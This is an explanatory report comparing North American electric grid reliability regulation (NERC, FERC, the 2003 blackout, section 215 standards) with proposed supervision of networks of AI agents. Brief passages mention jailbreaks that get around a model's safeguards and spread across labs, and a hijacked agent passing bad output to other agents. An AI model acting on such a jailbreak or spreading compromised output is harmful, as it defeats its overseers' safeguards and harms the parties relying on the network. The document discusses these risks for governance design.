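# Electric Reliability Organizations as a Model for Supervising Networks of AI Agents

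## How electric grids are supervised, and why AI agents invite the comparison

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces mandatory technical rules, called reliability standards, for the high-voltage grid in the continental United States, much of Canada and a small part of Mexico. In the United States, it works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Congress set up this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout left more than 50 million people without power. The legal term for a body in NERC's position is "electric reliability organization". The standards cover the bulk-power system, which consists of the high-voltage lines, large generators and control systems that form the interconnected grid. They do not cover the local wires that run to homes and shops.

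The companies that must obey these standards also help write them. As companies deploy AI agents, some policy writers now propose the same kind of body for artificial intelligence. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, services or other agents. How well the comparison holds depends on why grids need common rules.

### Balance, frequency and shared faults

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power plants have to produce at each moment what customers use and what the lines lose as heat. Operators read this balance from the grid's frequency. The generators on a connected grid turn in step, and their speed determines the frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control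 Reference Document* (2021) compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. When several towns connect their tanks, the water level is the same in all of them.

Small mismatches between generation and demand occur all the time, and much of the correction is automatic. When frequency drops, many electric motors draw less power, and governors (speed controls on most generators) raise output. Control room operators make the remaining corrections. Companies known as balancing authorities match generation to demand within their own areas, and each must also supply the wider grid with a little extra generation, in proportion to its size, whenever frequency runs low. Reliability coordinators oversee the balancing authorities and can see across several utilities' systems.

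An interconnection is a set of grids that run at one shared frequency. North America has four major ones: Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec. An isolated utility needs standby capacity equal to its largest running unit in case that unit fails. Connected utilities can share standby capacity, and the loss of one plant moves frequency less because the system is larger. But a fault in one utility's system can also spread to its neighbours. In 1996, a local transmission outage in Idaho spread and cut power to two million people across fourteen US states, Canada and Mexico (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024, *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*).

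Engineers call such a sequence a cascading failure, in which each failure loads or disturbs other parts of the system until they fail too. Brummitt, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science*, explain that when a component fails, voltages and currents change throughout the network, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away rather than in a neighboring part. They add that hundreds of organizations operate portions of each interconnected grid and that none of them knows the state of the whole. A utility can therefore run its own equipment well and still lose power because of something it could not see.

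The main rule against cascades is the N-1 criterion, which requires a system of N components to keep working without a blackout when any one of them fails. Operators simulate plausible losses in advance, thousands of them every hour by Brummitt and colleagues' account, so they don't have to guess which component will fail, or why. If the loss of one line would overload another, they must change the flows before anything fails. This leaves capacity idle on an ordinary day, which costs money, and a company that competes on price has a reason to skimp on it if its competitors aren't bound to carry the same expense.

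N-1 is less reassuring when one fault makes many machines act at once. In 2024 a transmission outage in Virginia caused a sharp voltage spike, and the controls at dozens of data centers responded by switching from the grid to backup power to protect their chips and cooling systems. Grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. The larger grid kept running, but NERC warned that the same event among a large cluster of much bigger data centers would create an unacceptable risk of cascading shutdowns. The controls had worked as their owners intended, and the danger came from so many of them acting together.

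### Who supervises whom

FERC oversees NERC, NERC oversees six regional entities, and those entities oversee the companies on the grid. First and Faugust (2025), who are lawyers on FERC's staff, describe the agency's role in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. FERC certified NERC as the electric reliability organization in 2006. It must approve each standard before it becomes binding in the United States. It also reviews NERC's budget and rules of procedure and hears appeals against enforcement decisions. It can order NERC to address a subject, but it leaves the drafting of standards to NERC.

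NERC develops the standards with committees of industry experts, publishes assessments of the grid's condition, and trains and certifies industry staff. It delegates most compliance checking to the regional entities, which audit companies, make spot checks and receive companies' own reports of violations. FERC also lists investigating disturbances among the regional entities' duties, all of which are subject to NERC's oversight and FERC's own review.

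The registered entities, the companies that NERC lists as bound by its standards, are at the bottom of the chain. The list long held between 1,200 and 1,400 names, and it recently passed 1,800 after FERC pushed NERC to add more owners and operators of equipment such as wind and solar plants. NERC registers companies by function, such as generator owner, transmission operator or balancing authority, and some functions have size thresholds. Each standard states which functions it covers, so a company's duties depend on what it does on the grid, whatever kind of business it is. NERC's rules also let it register any company that matters to reliability, even one below the thresholds.

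None of the supervising bodies owns power lines or sells electricity. Utilities do both, and they answer to their customers and to the officials who set their rates. In much of the United States, Regional Transmission Organizations manage the transmission lines of many utilities together and run the markets in which generators compete. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2024) distinguishes these organizations, which plan the grid, from NERC, which writes and enforces the standards. In Texas, two bodies with similar names divide operation from oversight. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas operates the grid, while the Texas Reliability Entity, a regional entity, checks compliance with NERC's standards.

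FERC and NERC are now addressing the problem that the Virginia event exposed. In July 2026, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026), FERC directed NERC to file one or more standards for large computing loads by the end of the year, along with criteria for registering the companies responsible for them. A plan for a second phase of standards is due by March 2027. NERC had already published a white paper and issued an alert, but its white papers and guidelines are only advisory, and the new criteria and standards will not be binding until NERC and FERC complete their procedures. The order came two years after the event, which is slow by the standards of the AI industry, whose data centers caused the problem.

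### When an industry can police itself

NERC is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under government oversight. NERC's leaders worked out its design in the late 1990s, and First and Faugust trace that design to the securities exchanges and dealers' associations that regulate their own members under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

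Self-regulation ranges from a firm setting rules only for itself to what scholars call meta-regulation, in which a public authority has legal power over the self-regulator. Macey and colleagues note that many accounts place NERC at the meta-regulation end because FERC oversees it. They still prefer the term "self-regulation" because the law requires FERC to give NERC's judgment substantial deference, and because the layers of private governance seem to them much larger than the public part.

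Their article also lists the conditions under which scholars expect self-regulation to work. Industry members must have expertise and information that an outside regulator lacks, as in technical fields that change quickly. They must also have a reason to police one another fairly. This is most likely in a small, uniform and interconnected industry, where one member's disaster harms the rest. Nuclear power is the usual example, since a meltdown at one plant would bring public anger and new regulation to all the others. In a large and varied industry, firms can defect more easily, and strong members may write rules that burden their competitors. The industry's interests must also roughly match the public's, or an outside authority must be able to align them.

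NERC's leaders have long argued that the grid fits this description. Rick Sergel, a former president of NERC, said that the system was "only as strong as its weakest link", so every owner had an interest in how careful its neighbours were. The argument is sound where the physics supports it, but it gives owners a stronger reason to avoid cascades than to share their costs fairly. Whether NERC still meets the conditions is disputed, and Macey and colleagues think it largely does not.

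The division of power between an industry body and its overseer can also shift. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described in 2026 how this happened in the securities industry. The 1934 law let the exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC able to intervene when needed. After gaps emerged, Congress gave the agency wider power in 1975 to review the exchanges' decisions and change their rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which grew out of this system, still polices stockbrokers, but under much closer federal control than the system's designers first intended.

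### From single firms to networks of agents

An agent network consists of many AI agents, run by different parties, that exchange messages, tasks or payments. A manufacturer's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's sales agent for a quote, hire a third company's agent to check the contract and pay through a fourth. If the checking agent is wrong, or an attacker has taken it over, its bad output can spread to other agents in well-formed messages. A failure-containment rule, such as N-1 for grids, is set in advance and limits how far a failure can spread, whatever caused it.

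Supervising each firm means checking that its own agents are safe and that it manages them properly. Supervising the ecosystem also means setting rules for the connections between firms and watching for weaknesses that many of them share. Bank regulators make a similar distinction between microprudential rules, which protect individual banks, and macroprudential rules, which deal with risks that build up across the banking system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that current work on governing the most capable AI is almost entirely microprudential because it assesses one model or release at a time. In Mehta's example, a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that works on one laboratory's agents may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any single laboratory can respond through its own review.

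Agents can also fail together without communicating. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents with overlapping training data and similar underlying models may settle on the same strategy without any coordination, which could cause a stampede in a financial market. The Virginia data centers had a physical version of this problem, which a review of any one of them would have missed because its protection setting was sensible on its own.

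Firm-by-firm care also falls short for an economic reason. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that firms open to contagion from one another spend too little on prevention. The firm that pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit, so the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. The paper also concludes that monitoring cannot replace structural prevention, but that result assumes an irreversible disaster. Most blackouts end within hours or days, so the grid's rules give detection and recovery a larger role.

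### Why study a grid body beside financial supervisors

Finance has so far supplied the leading template for supervising AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Under his plan, set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, laboratories would submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the US market. The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order had stalled by August. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead prefers an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that would have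 the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Both plans put the checkpoint at the release of a single model. That is a reasonable place to look for dangerous capabilities, but much of what can go wrong in an agent network depends on what the model connects to afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a certificate issued at one moment loses its value when the system keeps changing.

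In *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, cyber policy adviser Christopher Covino proposes the electric grid as a model for regulating AI. Covino's case is partly political, since companies that would fight a new government regulator might accept a body whose standards they help write. Covino expects objections about lax standards and industry capture, and responds by calling for strong federal oversight and a voice for civil society. Covino discusses AI developers in general but says little about links between agents, where the grid's experience is most distinctive.

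Since NERC borrowed its legal form from finance, the form is not the main reason to study it. Its subject matter is. Financial supervisors worry about solvency, and one of their chief tools is capital, money that a bank must hold so that it can absorb losses. Mehta tries to carry this tool over to the AI systems that laboratories use internally. The size of a model's safety buffer would depend partly on its "effective compute-at-risk":

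ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A its autonomy and R its reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector. A model with a higher score would need a larger buffer. The buffer would consist of network isolation, limits on the model's tools, caps on the speed of deployment, and audits, rather than capital. These requirements look much like a set of engineering standards.

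NERC routinely works with engineering standards, which specify what equipment and operators must withstand. Protective devices on the grid act within seconds or less, before people could confer. Finance also has automatic safeguards, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that macroprudential instruments in finance focus on human failure and do not address failures that emerge between agents. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which is mainly about the mathematics of running AI systems safely, concludes from power grids that monitoring and fallback should be part of the design from the start.

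Every operator in an interconnection can read the same frequency and see immediately when electricity supply and demand are out of balance. A network of AI agents has no comparable physical quantity, and a statute cannot create one, so its supervisors would have to decide what to measure before they could set a limit on it.

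## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the end of voluntary rules

Grid operators had a shared frequency to watch long before they had binding rules. From 1968 until 2007, utilities in most of North America followed NERC's rules voluntarily. This arrangement ended because of the 2003 blackout, which began in Ohio, and a law that NERC had largely drafted before the blackout.

### Compliance by peer pressure

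In 1962 utilities formed an informal committee to write voluntary operating guides for their connected systems. Three years later a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment when a reading passes a set limit, started a blackout across the Northeast. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the relay opened one of five lines that carried power from an Ontario plant toward Toronto. The operators did not know that its limit was 375 megawatts. Power shifted to the other four lines, which disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the disturbance spread until 30 million people had lost power.

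A bill to create a council on power coordination failed in 1967, but it prompted the utilities to form their own body. They founded the National Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was then called, on June 1, 1968, according to NERC's *Milestones*. Its members proposed criteria, NERC turned them into voluntary rules, and the utilities relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest for compliance. Companies didn't have to fix the deficiencies that audits found. The regional councils funded NERC with dues from the companies it was supposed to monitor.

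This worked tolerably while the industry was a limited number of experienced utilities that competed little with each other. Competition in the 1990s brought in newer companies with less experience of running connected systems, and the Task Force observed that utilities became less willing to spend money on transmission reliability that earned them nothing. In 1992 NERC's board declared that compliance should be mandatory, but had no power to require it. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules.

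In 2002 Ontario became the first jurisdiction in North America to make reliability standards mandatory, according to *After the Blackout* (2015), a paper by Canada's Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference. The standards did not protect the province from the 2003 blackout, because the failure started in the United States.

### The afternoon of August 14, 2003

The day was hot in northern Ohio, but not unusually so. Demand on FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid there, peaked at 12,165 megawatts, well below its record of 13,299. Its reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 local operating areas. According to the Task Force's modeling, the system could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures at 15:05 Eastern time.

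By then MISO had lost much of its ability to anticipate failures. It relied on a state estimator, a program that fits incoming measurements to a model of the grid, and on a second program that uses the result to test what would happen if another line or plant failed. At about 12:15 the estimator began to give bad results because the model showed an Indiana line as working when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the entry, forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. Staff noticed the omission at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again, this time because the model omitted a line outage in southern Ohio, in an area that belonged to another coordinator, PJM. MISO did not have both programs running normally until 16:04.

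FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms shortly after 14:14, when the alarm software stalled. The main server hosting it failed at 14:41. The software, still stalled, then moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working, and they first heard that the alarms had failed at 15:42. FirstEnergy had no system to alert the operators when the alarm software failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

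Three 345-kilovolt lines that helped supply Cleveland and Akron then failed within 36 minutes:

- Harding-Chamberlin at 15:05:41, carrying 44 percent of its rated load
- Hanna-Juniper at 15:32:03, carrying 88 percent
- Star-South Canton at 15:41:35, carrying 93 percent of its emergency rating

Each line had touched a tree. The Task Force attributed this to trees growing into space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear, whereas short accounts usually say that the lines sagged into the trees. Power lines do sag as they heat up, but these were within their ratings. Near the third line, investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the cleared strip. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) likewise assigns responsibility to the organizations in charge of clearing the lines, since blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose".

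After the first line failed, the system no longer met the N-1 criterion, and NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to meet it again. The second line failed after 26 minutes, so even an operator who knew about the first failure and used the full 30 minutes would have been too late.

People outside the control room could see some of what was happening. American Electric Power, the neighboring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that the Star-South Canton line had briefly disconnected, and phoned again at 15:19. With no alarm on the screen, FirstEnergy's operator saw no problem. MISO called at 15:36 to warn what would happen if the Hanna-Juniper line failed, but the line had already failed four minutes earlier. At 15:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and warned FirstEnergy that it was "going to have a bigger problem". By then the shift supervisor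 had told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could still have averted the wider blackout, but only by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. The company had no system there to do this automatically when voltage dropped, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

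### Seven minutes

With the three large lines out of service, power moved onto smaller 138-kilovolt lines. Sixteen of these eventually failed, and parts of Akron lost power. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast of the state, also disconnected, although it had not touched anything.

The relay on that line worked by dividing voltage by current:

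Z = V / I

Z is the apparent impedance. In a short circuit, voltage falls and current rises, so Z drops sharply and the relay disconnects the line. But Z also drops when a line is heavily overloaded and the voltage around it is low, and a relay that measures only Z cannot distinguish an overload from a short circuit. These relays have three zones. Zone 1 covers most of the line and acts at once, while zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches much farther, as a backup in case other relays fail, and acts after a second or two. A zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, as its settings required.

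Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines disconnected in the same way, some of them on zone 2 settings that engineers had extended to act like zone 3. The Task Force found that these relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, some overloaded lines might have stayed in service for as long as 20 or 30 minutes, which could have given operators time to disconnect customers. Each relay protected its own line but put the network at greater risk, much as the Virginia data centers did in 2024 by protecting their own equipment. Designers of automatic cut-offs for AI agents would face a similar problem if heavy but legitimate traffic produced the same readings as an attack.

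Two more lines in Ohio failed at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. The lines across Michigan failed between 16:10:36 and 16:10:38, and Cleveland lost its last large connection to Pennsylvania about 0.2 seconds later. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland still needed power, and the only major route left ran the long way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Relays along the route reacted to the surge, and by 16:10:45 most of the Northeast and Ontario had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection.

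The separated area had too little generation for its demand and soon broke into smaller islands, sections of grid that run on their own. Most of New England and part of western New York kept their power, but most of the rest had lost it by 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star failed. More than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

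### The rules they broke

A NERC team identified seven violations of its operating policies, which the Task Force published in its final report.

| Organization | Violation | NERC policy |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing Harding-Chamberlin | 2 (transmission) |
| FirstEnergy | Did not warn neighboring systems of an impending emergency | 5 (emergencies) |
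| FirstEnergy | Did not use its analysis programs to assess the state of its system | 4 (monitoring) and 5 |
| FirstEnergy | Gave operators monitoring equipment that did not alert them to important changes | 4 |
| MISO | Did not notify other reliability coordinators of possible problems | 9 (reliability coordinators) |
| MISO | Used out-of-date data to support real-time operations | 9 |
| MISO and PJM | Had no joint procedure for a problem that one saw in the other's area near their boundary | 9 |

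None of the seven violations concerns trees or the relay settings that spread the failure. NERC had no standard for trimming trees or for the clearance around a line. The Task Force argued that FirstEnergy had neglected a general duty to maintain its equipment's ratings, but the company's five-year trimming cycle was normal for the industry. NERC's policy on the last item in the table was so vague that investigators could not say exactly which requirement MISO and PJM had violated.

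Penalties alone would not have been enough. The Task Force found several NERC rules too vague to enforce and reported that NERC and the industry had known about some of the gaps but moved slowly to close them. Because the industry drafted the rules and voted on them, the Task Force held it at least as responsible as NERC for their weakness. The Task Force claimed only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted the start of this blackout". That seems right, since a binding rule on tree clearance, which nobody had written, would have dealt directly with the first cause.

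### A law drafted before the blackout

The present model was proposed six years before the blackout that is often credited with creating it. In 1997 two panels, one set up by the US Department of Energy and the other by NERC, studied how to keep the grid reliable in a competitive market. Both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory, that an independent self-regulatory organization should write and enforce them, and that Congress would have to pass a law. According to First and Faugust, NERC's panel asked for authority to set, measure and enforce standards; independent governance; federal oversight; and self-regulation, to keep technical experts involved.

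NERC reorganized itself to fit the plan within about a year. Agreeing on legislation was harder, and most of the dispute was over the role of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power. NERC, the Energy Department and industry groups combined the best parts of several drafts, and NERC's board approved the result on February 1, 1999. Its supporters included associations of private utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron. The Clinton administration's electricity bill largely adopted the text, as did other bills in the House and Senate. None of them passed. The bills were meant to restructure the electricity industry, so enacting the reliability text required agreement on restructuring too.

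The Task Force's April 2004 report made 46 recommendations. The one it called most important was that Congress enact the reliability provisions already pending in two energy bills. Under these provisions, an independent body would write standards, and FERC would approve them or send them back.

According to FERC's *Power Blackout*, the commission set out a reliability policy nine days after the report, but it lacked full authority over many of the companies that needed to follow the rules. In November 2004 NERC rewrote its scattered policies as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary.

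The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005. According to First and Faugust, it contained NERC's consensus text almost verbatim. They credit the blackout with creating the political momentum to pass that text. This fits the record, since the same language had failed repeatedly before 2003, though no one can show that it would have kept failing without the blackout. Blackouts do not always lead to legislation. The one in 1965 led to a voluntary council, and the western blackouts of 1996 led to a few contracts.

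The 2003 blackout did change what the standards were expected to cover. The Task Force asked for enforceable rules on tree clearance and line ratings, better emergency training, and a review of relay settings, none of which followed from the general design of 1997.

By 2003 the grid's main interest groups had already agreed on who would write the rules and who would approve them, so Congress had a text ready once there were enough votes to pass it. The 2026 proposals for a similar AI body have not reached that stage. Hassabis and Amodei still disagree about how much power a new body should have on its first day.

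Even with an agreed text, the change was slow. FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and they became binding on June 18. This was almost four years after the blackout and more than eight years after NERC's board approved its draft of the law.

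## FERC's power to order or reject standards but not write them

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in the 2005 energy law, and the first 83 standards became binding under it. The section lets FERC reject a standard or order NERC to produce one, but it does not let FERC draft or edit the text. The hardest disputes over this limit have come when FERC ordered a standard and the industry voted it down.

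### What section 215 allows

Under section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, FERC may certify one electric reliability organization. The organization must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but give them and other interested parties a fair say in choosing its directors. When it develops standards, it must give notice, take public comment and balance the interests involved. Because the law requires this process, NERC can't drop the industry's part in drafting to save time. Congress also specified that the organization is not a US government agency.

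Section 215 defines reliable operation as running the grid within its limits so that a sudden disturbance or the unexpected failure of a component does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. Congress assumed that parts would fail and asked for rules that stop those failures from spreading, which is a narrower goal than preventing every outage.

To approve a standard, FERC must find it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". First and Faugust point out that Congress assembled this test from older parts of the Act, none of which dealt with reliability. If FERC disapproves of all or part of a proposal, it must remand it (return it to NERC for further work). FERC may also issue a directive without waiting for a proposal, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. A directive orders NERC to submit a new or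 changed standard on a specific matter, and FERC's regulations allow it to set a deadline.

FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when judging a standard's content, but it must not defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. This exception is sensible because competitors help write NERC's rules, and a technical requirement can also keep a rival out of the market.

FERC can propose changes to NERC's rules of procedure as well as review them. This power matters in practice because the rules determine how the industry votes on a standard and which companies must register.

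Other limits protect the states' authority. Neither FERC nor NERC can use section 215 to make a company build power plants or lines, or to set standards for the safety or adequacy of electric service. Adequacy means having enough capacity to meet demand. States may act on these matters as long as their actions do not contradict a reliability standard. FERC decides whether a state's action does so within 90 days of receiving an application. New York may set stricter rules than NERC's if they do not make the grid less reliable elsewhere. Section 215 does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii.

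### From a request to a binding rule

A standard begins as a Standard Authorization Request, a document that describes a problem and the scope of a possible rule. NERC's Standards Committee posts the request for comment, then decides whether to authorize drafting. A team of industry specialists writes the text and a plan for phasing it in. Companies comment and vote on the draft, and the team revises it, sometimes several times, before a final ballot. If the draft passes and NERC's board adopts it, NERC's staff file it with FERC.

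The ballot does not simply count companies. NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment they belong to, as NERC (2026) reminded members before a recent ballot. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual*, the result is an average across segments:

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Each s is the share of yes votes among the yes and no votes in one segment, and n is the number of segments voting. A draft normally passes if A is at least two-thirds and enough registered voters take part. Segments with fewer than ten voters count for less.

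Suppose only three segments vote, and 80 of 100 generators, 45 of 50 transmission owners and 2 of 10 large customers vote yes. The shares are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.63, so the draft fails even though 79 percent of the voters supported it. This method stops a segment with many members from outvoting the others, but it also lets a minority with slightly more than a third of the weighted vote block a standard.

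The process is slow even when FERC starts it. On June 15, 2023, FERC told NERC to write a standard on planning transmission for extreme heat and cold. A board paper from NERC (2024) presents the resulting standard, TPL-008-1, for adoption in December 2024, almost 18 months later and before FERC's own review.

### The first review

In Order No. 672, issued in 2006, FERC explained how it would use its new powers. A standard should have a stated reliability goal and a technically sound way of reaching it. It should make clear who must do what and include a way to measure compliance. It need not require the industry's best practice, but FERC warned NERC against compromises that adopted the "lowest common denominator", meaning the least effective practice in North America, if that practice did not protect the grid. Companies could cite the cost of compliance as a concern, but not to justify a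 standard that low.

FERC also interpreted "due weight" narrowly. NERC would have to justify each proposal, and its expertise would not create a presumption in its favor. FERC refused to presume that a standard was acceptable just because it had come through a process accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which certifies the procedures of bodies that write industry standards. It accepted such a process as one reasonable way to provide openness and balance, but worried that the process would be slow.

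NERC submitted 107 standards for the first review. In Order No. 693, issued in March 2007, FERC approved 83, held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information, and remanded none. FERC thought many of the approved standards needed significant improvement, so it ordered NERC to modify 56 of them. The order contained more than 330 directives.

One commenter objected that Congress had not given FERC the power to approve a standard on conditions. FERC replied that it was taking two independent actions, both of which section 215 allowed. It approved the standard as written, then used its power over specific matters to order a change. FERC added that NERC could submit an alternative to the outcome described in a directive if it showed that the result would be at least as effective.

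That concession kept FERC from formally writing the text, but FERC still decided whether an alternative was as good as its own suggestion, which gave it considerable power over the result.

### Why FERC seldom remands

FERC continued to approve standards and order changes to them. First and Faugust's 2025 count found that it had remanded only three proposed standards, three of NERC's official interpretations of standards, and one definition. FERC issued directives far more often, and NERC counted 819 of them in 76 FERC orders between January 2007 and March 2016. The 2008 order approving the first set of cybersecurity standards also directed 106 modifications to them.

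The practical reason is that an approved standard takes effect while a drafting team works on the changes. If FERC remands a standard instead, companies continue under the previous version, or under no binding rule if none exists. If FERC had remanded the 56 flawed standards in 2007, much of the grid would have stayed under the voluntary system that had failed in 2003.

The three remands came in cases where FERC thought the proposal was worse than waiting:

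- In 2010 FERC returned a standard on balancing supply and demand from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, the regional body for the Western Interconnection, because the council had not supported it adequately.
- In 2012 it returned a planning standard that would have let utilities plan to cut off customers after a single failure. FERC found the provision vague and unenforceable, and said that it did not respond to earlier directives.
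- In 2020 it returned changes to a standard on equipment ratings, which NERC had proposed as part of an effort to retire unnecessary requirements.

The 2010 case is a good test of due weight, because section 215 requires FERC to respect the expertise of a regional body that covers a whole interconnection. FERC said it had done so and still found too little evidence. In the 2012 and 2020 cases, NERC proposed changes to existing standards, so FERC's rejections did not leave those subjects without a rule.

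FERC's practice of approving standards first and ordering fixes later created a large backlog of directives. In its early years, NERC's standards program consisted mainly of answering these directives, and its board discussed how to rank the projects. Companies complained that they could not follow so many projects at once and that drafting teams took specialists away from their regular jobs. These specialists were often the people who understood the equipment best, so the shortage constrained a system that relies on industry expertise.

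### The 2010 dispute

In 2010, FERC reviewed NERC's first three years of work. Industry groups argued during the review that FERC's many prescriptive directives failed to give due weight to NERC's expertise and undermined its independence. FERC answered that NERC was supposed to be independent of the companies it regulated, and that supervising NERC was FERC's job.

FERC itself complained about delay. In 2007 NERC expected to finish most standards within 12 months and more complicated ones within 15. By NERC's figures, the average was 21.7 months. After three years NERC had responded to only about 15 percent of the directives in Order No. 693.

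Industry votes, as well as slow drafting, could hold up changes that FERC had ordered. FERC cited a project in which voters had rejected such a change, delaying it indefinitely. It called this "balloting down" and regarded it as a misuse of the process. In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its rules of procedure so that a vote could not stop NERC from complying with a directive. That month it also set deadlines for some standards and proposed to remand another.

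NERC, trade associations and others asked FERC to reconsider. They argued that if NERC had to deliver what FERC ordered regardless of the vote, FERC would be dictating the content of standards, which Congress had left to NERC. They said the change would also defeat the open and balanced process that section 215 requires and leave NERC's technical experts with no real role. FERC also faced the argument that a directive required NERC only to consider the matter.

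FERC denied the requests later that year. It said that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how, including by finding a different solution that worked equally well. Anyone who disagreed with a directive could ask FERC to reconsider it and then go to court, but once the directive was final, NERC had to comply. FERC pointed out that the law requires openness and balance but not the particular ANSI process NERC used. Due weight depended on NERC explaining its technical reasoning. Without an explanation, FERC wrote, there would be "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to".

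FERC had the better reading of the law. Section 215 lets it order NERC to submit a standard, and that power would accomplish little if just over a third of the weighted vote could block every standard drafted in response. But the companies had a fair point about how directives work in practice. A drafting team that departs from FERC's suggestion has to defend its alternative to FERC itself, so copying the suggestion is often easiest.

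### Overriding the ballot

NERC wrote the new rule, and FERC approved it in 2011 as section 321 of NERC's rules of procedure. It applies when the ordinary process does not produce a draft that answers a FERC directive. NERC's board can then take one of three steps:

- return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions
- hold a technical conference and then a new vote, in which 60 percent approval is enough
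- tell the committee or NERC's management to prepare a draft that complies

FERC still does not write the standard under this rule. The power to proceed despite a vote against the standard belongs to NERC's board, which section 215 requires to be independent of the industry.

Several commenters asked FERC to use directives judiciously, and FERC said that it would issue them only when appropriate. It issued fewer after 2010, and by March 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 directives issued since 2007. NERC and the industry began to argue for a "steady state" of roughly 100 standards that companies could learn to follow without constant changes. FERC helped by inviting NERC in 2012 to look for requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability. In 2013 NERC proposed retiring 34 requirements from 19 standards, and FERC agreed.

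FERC continued to order new standards when it saw new threats, including geomagnetic disturbances caused by solar storms, physical attacks on important grid sites, and weaknesses in the supply chain for grid equipment. First and Faugust infer that FERC acts on its own initiative when a threat is serious and NERC seems unlikely to deal with it in time.

In 2023 NERC added another override, for standards that its own board has called for, so the board can act on a problem that FERC has not raised. By then the 2011 override had gone unused for more than a decade.

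It was first used in 2024, on rules for inverter-based resources, which are sources such as solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through power electronics. In Order No. 901, issued in 2023, FERC had told NERC to write a large set of standards for these resources. Because of the amount of work, FERC let NERC submit them in three groups (FERC, 2026). The first group included PRC-029-1, which requires this equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. Voters rejected early drafts, and FERC's deadline was in November 2024.

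NERC's board invoked section 321 in August. At the technical conference in September, engineers could work through the disputed requirements in public. Voters then passed a revised draft, and the board adopted it in October, in time for the deadline. Knowing that the board could have ordered NERC's management to write a draft instead probably made it easier for the voters to agree.

How to apply PRC-029-1 was still unsettled after it passed. NERC posted guidance on enforcement discretion for the standard in August 2026, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional entity for Texas. NERC filed the second group of standards in November 2025, and FERC approved it in February 2026. By August 2026, one standard in the third group had passed its final ballot and was on its way to NERC's board.

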